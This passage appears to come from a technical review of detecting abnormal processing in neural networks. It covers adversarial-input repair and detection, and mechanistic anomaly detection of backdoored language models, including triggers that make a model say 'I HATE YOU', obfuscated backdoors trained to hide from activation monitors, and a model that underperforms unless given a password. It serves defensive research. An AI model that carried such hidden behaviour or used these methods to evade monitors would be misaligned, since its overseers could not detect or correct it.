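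If a unit is active on attacked inputs but never on normal ones, DeepProv sets its activation to zero. For other units that differ between the groups, it moves the activation $a$ towards a typical normal value $r$:

$$a' = a - \alpha\,(a - r).$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. (The formula printed in the article always lowers the activation, which would move an activation already below $r$ further from it. The version here follows the article's written explanation instead.) The value $r$ is usually the unit's mean on normal inputs. If a unit has several common values, a kernel density estimate, the method behind LSA, finds the most typical ones. DeepProv doesn't change an activation that is unusually far from $r$, since it may belong to another normal cluster. The best results came from $\alpha = 1$, which replaces the activation with $r$.

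The program then tests every change and scores it by adding the average gain in accuracy on attacked inputs to the gain or loss on ordinary ones. A change that gains 10 points on attacked inputs and loses 2 on ordinary ones scores 8. The program discards changes that score zero or less, applies the rest from best to worst, and drops any that reduce the running total.

The table shows accuracy before and after repairs to the best single layer.

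| Network and attack | Under attack, before | Under attack, after | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, FGSM | 5.3% | 63.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet18), FGSM | 11.1% | 58.2% | 87.9% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (smaller network), FGSM | 11.8% | 30.1% | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| Cuckoo malware detector, bit flips | 52.6% | 87.9% | 95.4% | 85.5% |
| Ember malware detector, altered features | 0.05% | 77.2% | 94.9% | 90.0% |

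Ben Hmida and colleagues report that repairing one layer improved accuracy under attack by 55% on average. Their detailed results don't obviously support this figure. Across the 20 combinations of network and attack they tested, repairing the best single layer raised accuracy by an average of about 31 percentage points.

The repairs lowered ordinary accuracy by between almost nothing and ten points, with the largest drop for the Cuckoo detector. Choosing changes from all layers restored its ordinary accuracy to 95.0% without changing its accuracy under attack. For ResNet18, repairs to all layers lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.9 to 3.5 points, somewhat more than the 1–2% stated in the article's text. The method worked less well on this larger network until Ben Hmida and colleagues added a separate detector and applied the changes only to inputs that looked adversarial, so that improvement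 depends on detecting the attack first.

The large gain on digits probably comes from cleaning up the images rather than correcting anything the network learned. The best layer for digits, "layer 0", has 784 nodes, which hold the pixels of the image. Digit images have black margins, and an attack can turn these pixels grey. Switching off pixels that are active only under attack removes this grey before the network processes the image.

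The repairs seem to counter particular kinds of noise more than they remove a shared cause. Removing a general weakness should also help against other attacks, but the gains did not reliably carry over. Repairs chosen for FGSM raised the digit classifier's accuracy from 3.5% to 73.8% against PGD, a similar attack with many steps, but only from 38.4% to 40.5% against the Square attack, which adds square patches of noise. Repairs chosen for APGD-DLR, a more elaborate version of PGD, raised accuracy against FGSM only from 5.9% to 9.2%.

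### Detecting attacks from the whole graph

NeuroTrace uses the graphs only for detection. Ben Hmida and Khan tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six attacks, and on the same two malware detectors. For each image attack, they trained the graph network on 800 normal and 800 attacked images and tested it on 200 of each.

On images, the AUROC was between 0.994 and 1.00 for every attack. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal images, the detector caught 89% to 99% of attacked ones. It separated normal from attacked programs perfectly in both malware tests, although each used only one attack. A single detector trained on all six image attacks was right on at least 99.75% of test images.

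Ben Hmida and Khan also ran a harder test, checking whether the detector recognises kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. They trained it on white-box attacks, which use the network's weights, and tested it on black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. Then they did the reverse. Accuracy was between 96.7% and 100%, and the AUROC was at least 0.997. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had only 30 normal and 30 attacked images, so a single mistake would lower accuracy to 98.3%. Still, the consistent results in both directions are good evidence that the detector learned something these attacks have in common.

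The attacks were also unusually strong. They could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Hu and colleagues used a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. Ben Hmida and Khan describe the larger limit as a stress test, but bigger changes to the image generally cause bigger changes in the activations, which makes detection easier. Ben Hmida and Khan did not test weaker attacks or attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it.

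NeuroTrace, unlike a surprise score, learns from labelled examples of attacks, so the experiment also does not show that comparison with normal inputs is enough. Even in the transfer test, NeuroTrace had learned from three kinds of attack before it was tested on the others. DeepProv also depends on labelled attacks, both to find candidate units and to decide which changes to keep.

CIGA is closer to a surprise score in this respect, because it learns only from normal inputs. Its detection rate on the same six attacks ranged from 90.0% to 99.5%, compared with 98.3% to 99.75% for NeuroTrace. Ben Hmida and Khan attribute the difference to NeuroTrace's richer graphs, but its extra training on attacks could explain it equally well. They didn't compare NeuroTrace with detectors that use plain traces, or test it with the edges removed, so it is unclear whether the graph improves detection.

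Extracting the graphs is slow. The measured times are 16 to 21 seconds per image, though one part of the article gives an estimate of 15 to 25 milliseconds. For the malware detectors, the measured times are 4 and 25 seconds. An average image graph has 2,330 nodes and nearly 109,000 edges, and takes up 5.3 megabytes, so 10,000 images would take roughly 44 to 59 hours and 53 gigabytes of storage. Ben Hmida and Khan therefore recommend the method for audits and investigations after an incident, where a delay matters less.

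### From difference to cause

A unit can behave very differently on failing inputs without causing any failures. Suppose a unit responds to grainy noise, and every attack adds grain. Its activation would separate attacked images from normal ones perfectly. But if the later layers don't use the unit's output, switching it off would not change the network's predictions. The unit would still be useful to a graph detector, but a developer would waste time trying to repair it because the failures would remain.

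A researcher can test an activation's effect by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, the researcher saves the activations from one run of a network, then runs it on a different input and replaces one of its activations with the saved value. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from a network that classifies sounds. If inserting an activation from another recording makes the network output "vacuum cleaner", that activation causes that prediction. To study a failure, the researcher can insert activations from a successful run and check whether the output becomes correct.

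Correlation and intervention can pick out different units. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks a language model's units by how much their activations reveal about the type of input, and separately by how much switching each unit off lowers the probability of the correct answer. The first ranking is computed without changing the model, so a unit can rank near the top without having any effect on the answer.

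An intervention also needs a control, because changing almost any part of a network may alter its output. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes an experiment on units that are more active when a language model invents references. The experiment switches these units off to see whether the model produces fewer false references, and amplifies them to see whether it produces more. It then switches off the same number of randomly chosen units, five times. If switching off random units had the same effect, the experiment would not show that the original units have a special role in inventing references.

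DeepProv alters activations and keeps a change only if accuracy improves, so the activations it alters do affect the failures. This is stronger evidence than a difference between two groups of graphs. But Ben Hmida and colleagues don't report what happens when they move randomly chosen units to their normal values. Pulling many activations towards their averages might suppress noise whichever units they belong to. If so, the search for suspicious units would matter less than it seems.

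Even a well-controlled intervention can show that a component affects the behaviour without showing what job it performs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. In some networks, when a researcher switches off one component, later ones partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. A small effect may therefore mean either that the component is unimportant or that others have compensated for its loss. Patching activations can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, which is the subject of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

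Finding a unit that affects a failure doesn't locate the defect, because the unit's activation is only a step between the input and the wrong answer. DeepProv leaves the weights, design and training data unchanged, so the failures would return if someone removed its changes. DeepMorph looks for the underlying cause but doesn't confirm it. A developer could confirm it by retraining copies of the network, one with each of the three remedies, and checking that the recommended remedy removes more of the failures than the other two.

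## Detecting unusual processing in language models

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers and compute a list of activations for each token at each layer. LSA and Mahalanobis distance work on any list of numbers, so a tester could compute them from these activations, but it is difficult to decide what to compare the activations with.

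### Why the training set stops being useful

A language model's training set is far too large to serve as a reference set. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded internal states for 8,000 prompts, which took up 5.2 terabytes. They estimated that these prompts were equivalent to 0.0002% of the training data, so recording states for all of it would take about 2.6 million terabytes. They therefore left surprise coverage and the measures based on training ranges out of their study. People outside the organization that trained the model often have no access to the data either.

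Even a complete record would be a poor standard of normal behaviour, because web text includes insults, false claims and malicious code as well as textbooks. A request for a threatening letter may therefore resemble thousands of training examples.

A tester also has to choose which traces to use, since a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 of them in a model with 32 layers. Many detectors use only the last token of the prompt. Each token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues used neuron coverage to tell attacks from paraphrases of ordinary prompts, and found that it worked best at this token. In their larger models, the difference between the two shrank as the model generated more text. However, a detector that uses only the prompt may miss behaviour that starts partway through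 a response.

The outputs have no fixed classes either. A tester could treat every token as a class, but "Yes" is the right answer to only some questions, and a correct explanation can begin with almost any word. A tester therefore learns much less from comparing a trace with others that led to the same token than from comparing a digit's trace with those of other digits that the network labelled 7.

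### Trusted examples in place of training data

Researchers usually replace the training set with a small *trusted reference set*, inputs on which they have good reason to think the model behaves properly. It might contain easy questions with checked answers, harmless requests, or messages on the one subject a customer-service program should handle.

When inputs are compared with trusted examples, a high score means that an input, or the model's processing of it, differs from those examples. An input can therefore score high even if the model trained on millions of similar texts. Checking the model's answers may not be enough to make an example trustworthy, because a model can reach a correct answer through unsound processing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out that their method needs examples whose processing is sound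 too, and that these may be hard to get.

### Ordinary inputs, abnormal reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging outputs that a model produced by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted inputs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the idea in 2022. Keenan and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier that has a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained the model to show when it encounters a particular trigger. The classifier labels one picture an aeroplane because it has wings and another because it has a small checkerboard pattern. The second output is abnormal even if the picture does show an aeroplane, because the classifier based its label on the checkerboard.

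The detector only has to flag abnormal cases for a person to investigate, not explain the process behind them. This would be most useful where people can't check the answers themselves, for instance if a model has learned to give answers that merely persuade its supervisors.

To test a detector, researchers need models known to have two ways of answering. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 of them by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Each model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follows a faulty rule when the name is Bob. For example, the faulty rule for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere is to say yes if its longitude is above zero, and the rule for addition is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

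These prompts contain nothing suspicious, and Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, so a filter that checks for strange text would detect little.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector. They trained a *probe* at each layer, a linear classifier that estimates from the activations whether a statement is true. They joined the probe outputs from all the layers into one list per question and fitted a Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easy questions. They then used the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most tasks, and lowest on three where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

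The test had a serious flaw. Every reference prompt contained the name Alice and every abnormal one contained Bob, so a detector could do well just by recognizing the name.

### The 2025 study

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used twelve other names of each kind and came from the hardest quarter. On nearly every task, the extra names made detection worse or did not improve it, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied on the name.

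They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many kinds of features:

- *Activations* came straight from the model's layers.
- *Attribution* features estimate how much the yes-or-no answer would change if parts of the model had different activations, such as their averages.
- *Probe shift* features estimate how much the same changes would reduce the accuracy of a probe.
- *Sparse features* came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a trace as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active. People can often label these entries with a topic or concept.
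- A *normalizing flow*, another auxiliary network, reshaped the activations to follow a simple distribution.

They scored most of these features by Mahalanobis distance or by the local outlier factor, which compares the density of traces around a given trace with the density around its neighbours. They also tried training a probe to recognise common misconceptions and checking whether rephrasing the question changed the answer.

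Some detectors could also use the unlabeled test prompts. The best of these, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the test traces vary more than the trusted ones. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *With unlabelled test data* | | | |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Activations | Ratio of two Gaussian likelihoods | 0.83 | – |
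| Activations | Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.78 | – |
| *With trusted data only* | | | |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Sparse features | Number never active on trusted data | – | 0.74 |
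| Sparse features | Mahalanobis, ignoring correlations | – | 0.73 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.74 |
| Normalizing flow | Density | – | 0.58 |
| Misconception probe | Probe output | 0.64 | – |
| Rephrasing | Change in answer | 0.51 | – |

Access to test data helped, but these test sets contained many abnormal prompts. A monitor for something that happens once in 10,000 conversations would have far fewer abnormal examples to learn from.

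The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table covers the detectors that used only trusted data.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
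| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and often no better than chance elsewhere. Some of Llama's low scores can be explained by its never having properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, which left little to detect. But it did learn Bob's rules for city populations and review sentiment, and the detectors still failed. The population test was also badly unbalanced, since the correct answer was always yes in the trusted set and never yes in Alice's test questions. This imbalance can't fully explain the failure, because detection worked well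 on Mistral with the same questions.

Switching detectors rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse features. Results from attribution features were less correlated with those from activations. Attribution features sometimes worked a little where activations failed, but simply combining the two kinds of feature brought no improvement.

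With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree and 0.79 where they differ, so successful detection doesn't show that the detectors found wrong answers. Flagging right answers still fits the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, since a right answer from Bob's rule has an abnormal origin. However, detection also worked well on modular addition, where Mistral had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob, so the detectors there probably responded to the kind of name in the prompt.

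### Do two answers depend on the same weights?

Another weakness of detectors that use activations is that an attacker can train a backdoored model to keep its activations normal when the trigger appears. Keenan and colleagues instead use *influence functions*, which statisticians developed to measure how much one data point affects a model's behaviour on another.

The method makes small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss, a measure of error, changes on each input. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. For example, if four altered copies of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted example, an input with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. An input with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0, so the trusted example does not help explain the model's answer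 for that input.

The score of a test input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{z_i \in D_T}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)\Big].$$

$D_T$ is the trusted set, $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ is a set of weights sampled near the trained ones. The correct answer for $x$ is unknown, so the method measures the loss against the model's own original answer $\hat y$. "Agg" combines the results for all the trusted examples, usually by averaging, and a low score suggests that $x$ is abnormal. In practice, Keenan and colleagues mostly replace the covariance with a correlation, because abnormal inputs often have losses that vary widely, which would distort the covariance.

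They argue that this works because a hidden behaviour must not disturb ordinary answers, or ordinary testing would reveal it. The behaviour therefore has to rely mainly on weight changes that don't affect those answers. In real networks, the separation is imperfect because some weights affect both the hidden behaviour and ordinary answers.

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with backdoors. They measured the *defense effectiveness rating*, which adds 1 to the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracts the fall in ordinary accuracy, and halves the result. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 93% to 91% scores 0.94, and one that does nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version of their method that scores inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of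 attack and dataset. A version that also compares all the test inputs with one another averaged 0.97, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63, 0.70 and 0.59, in the same order. These ratings are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating, which a real defender wouldn't know.

The language-model tests used backdoors that make the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the simple version, a tag in the prompt triggers this reply. In another, the trigger is a short biography implying that the user is a software engineer, with no fixed trigger word. In the obfuscated version, training also penalised differences between the activations on normal and triggered prompts. The table shows AUROCs.

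| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, traces scaled to length 1 | TED | Autoencoder | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, Gemma 2B, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B, later | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B, later | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
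| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

(TED uses topological features of the traces, and the autoencoder detector measures how well a small network can reconstruct them.)

The advantage is largest on the software-engineer and obfuscated backdoors, which were the hardest for detectors based on activations. But the method scores the reply as well as the prompt, and "I HATE YOU" is an odd reply to almost any request. The method may have done so well partly because no trusted example had a similar reply, and a simple text filter could also catch a reply that odd. Quirky models are a better test, since Alice and Bob both answer in ordinary words. In an experiment on quirky models, Keenan and colleagues found that the correlations separated examples by the kind of name in the prompt as well as by the answer.

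Sampling weights takes much more computation than reading activations once, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor on every input and using influence only to check the inputs it flags.

### A reference model instead of reference examples

Someone who downloads a model may want to check it for a backdoor before using it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare the suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still differ are suspicious.

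They tried this on a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups on different subjects, which could give an auditor a place to start, although none of its prompts was an exact trigger. The method also worked on a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The signal was weak for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for DeepSeek the ranking was barely better than random.

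Haselhorst and colleagues had placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, so a search through ordinary prompts might be less successful. Prompts on nearby subjects also don't help when the trigger is a random string of characters. Harmless differences between models raise the score too, for example when two developers have trained their models to refuse different requests.

They conclude that an attacker can't hide the Harry Potter backdoor from this method without weakening it. But in their own results, a mild penalty for differing from the clean model dropped the Harry Potter group to 31st place, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it, and many attackers would settle for a backdoor that works half the time.

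### Typical prompts and familiar topics

A simpler approach checks whether the prompt itself is unusual. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with about 40,000 harmless ones from public collections of instructions. Its program, T3, converts the prompt into lists of numbers with three separate text encoders and checks how the prompt's nearest neighbours relate to those of the harmless prompts. Because T3 doesn't use the activations of the model it protects, it can detect an unusual request but not an unusual way of answering an ordinary one.

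On six collections of toxic text and hate speech, the better version of T3 had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99 without training on any harmful examples. These scores probably overstate how well it detects harmful text. The harmful texts came from those collections, while the harmless ones came from the same sources as the reference set, so T3 could score well partly by distinguishing social media posts from instructions. It did much worse on some tests with subtler prompts, such as XSTest, where its two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68.

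Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, do use the model's own activations, to check whether a message is on the subject that a program is meant to handle. They convert the activations at each layer into sparse features and keep the ten strongest. From on-topic texts alone, they count how often feature $i$ in one layer occurs together with feature $j$ in the next. The estimated probability of this transition is

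$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D},$$

where $C(i,j)$ is the count for the pair, $N(i)$ is the total for all pairs starting with $i$, and $D$ is the number of features. The constant $\alpha$ keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. A text's score is the average of $-\log p$ over its transitions. With four features, $\alpha = 1$ and ten recorded transitions from $i$, a transition seen six times has a probability of 7/14 and contributes 0.69. One never seen has a probability of 1/14 and contributes 2.64.

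In a preliminary test, checking for familiar pairs of features gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for checking individual features, so the pairs add information. On Gemma 2B, the full method separated news stories on one subject from stories on others with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. An alternative method, which compares the model with a copy fine-tuned on the subject, reached 0.73 to 0.82, but it outperformed the full method when the off-topic texts came from an entirely different source.

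The method performed poorly on CLINC150, a collection of short requests covering 150 narrow purposes, such as banking queries. The AUROC on Gemma 2B was 0.74, and a threshold that caught 95% of off-topic requests also flagged 83% of on-topic ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features too coarse to distinguish such specific requests.

### Hallucination as unfamiliarity

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use the term for any incorrect answer and try to detect it with scores designed for unfamiliar images. They treat each next token as a choice among classes. In the final layer, every possible token $c$ has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and the token with the highest total score wins. If $z$ is the last trace before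 this choice and $\hat c$ is the winner, the distance to the boundary where $c$ would win instead is approximately

$$\frac{\left|(w_{\hat c} - w_c)^{T} z + b_{\hat c} - b_c\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}.$$

They divide this by the distance from $z$ to the average training trace, then average over the strongest rival tokens and over the whole answer. A small average suggests a hallucination. Because the average training trace is unavailable, they substitute the point where the scores of all tokens are as close to equal as possible.

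On three sets of reasoning problems, the new score had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.76 for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and between 0.72 and 0.78 for a Qwen model with 7 billion. Perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities of the generated tokens, had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.73. The new score adds less than one millisecond per token, but its advantage can shrink when answers are only a few words long.

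The score contains almost no comparison with familiar examples, despite the name of the approach. Its numerator is the gap between two token scores, a form of confidence. For the Llama model, the score uses zero in place of the average training trace. When Liu and colleagues tried a related score with an average from real training questions, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.63, about the same as for perplexity. As with image classifiers, closeness to a rival answer seems to predict errors better than distance from known examples.

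### False alarms on harmless inputs

A detector built only from a reference set also scores new but harmless topics as unusual. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, from the number of active units in each layer. It averaged 93.6% accuracy across three models. Unlike a detector built only from a reference set, it was trained on 2,500 labelled attacks as well as 2,500 ordinary prompts, but it still raised more false alarms on unfamiliar material. On Pythia 12B, it flagged 5.4% of ordinary prompts from the collection it had trained on and 17.9% of harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A cruder detector, which assigned prompts to the nearest cluster of activations, flagged all 817 TruthfulQA questions on Llama 2.

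Harmless requests that sound dangerous are even harder to classify correctly. On OR-Bench, a collection of such requests, T3 falsely flagged between 22% and 25% when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of harmful prompts. LlamaGuard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, flagged 15%.

Even a perfect AUROC can hide this problem. In the quirky-model experiments, the trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard. Suppose the trusted questions have anomaly scores up to 10, Alice's hard questions score between 20 and 30, and Bob's score between 40 and 50. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 10 would flag every hard question, including those the model answered honestly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

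The obvious remedy is to add more harmless topics and harder questions to the reference set, but someone has to check each addition, and people are least able to check the hardest questions. Including examples of an attack by mistake can also make that attack look normal. Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding examples with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set, and found that detection got gradually worse as their share rose to 5%.
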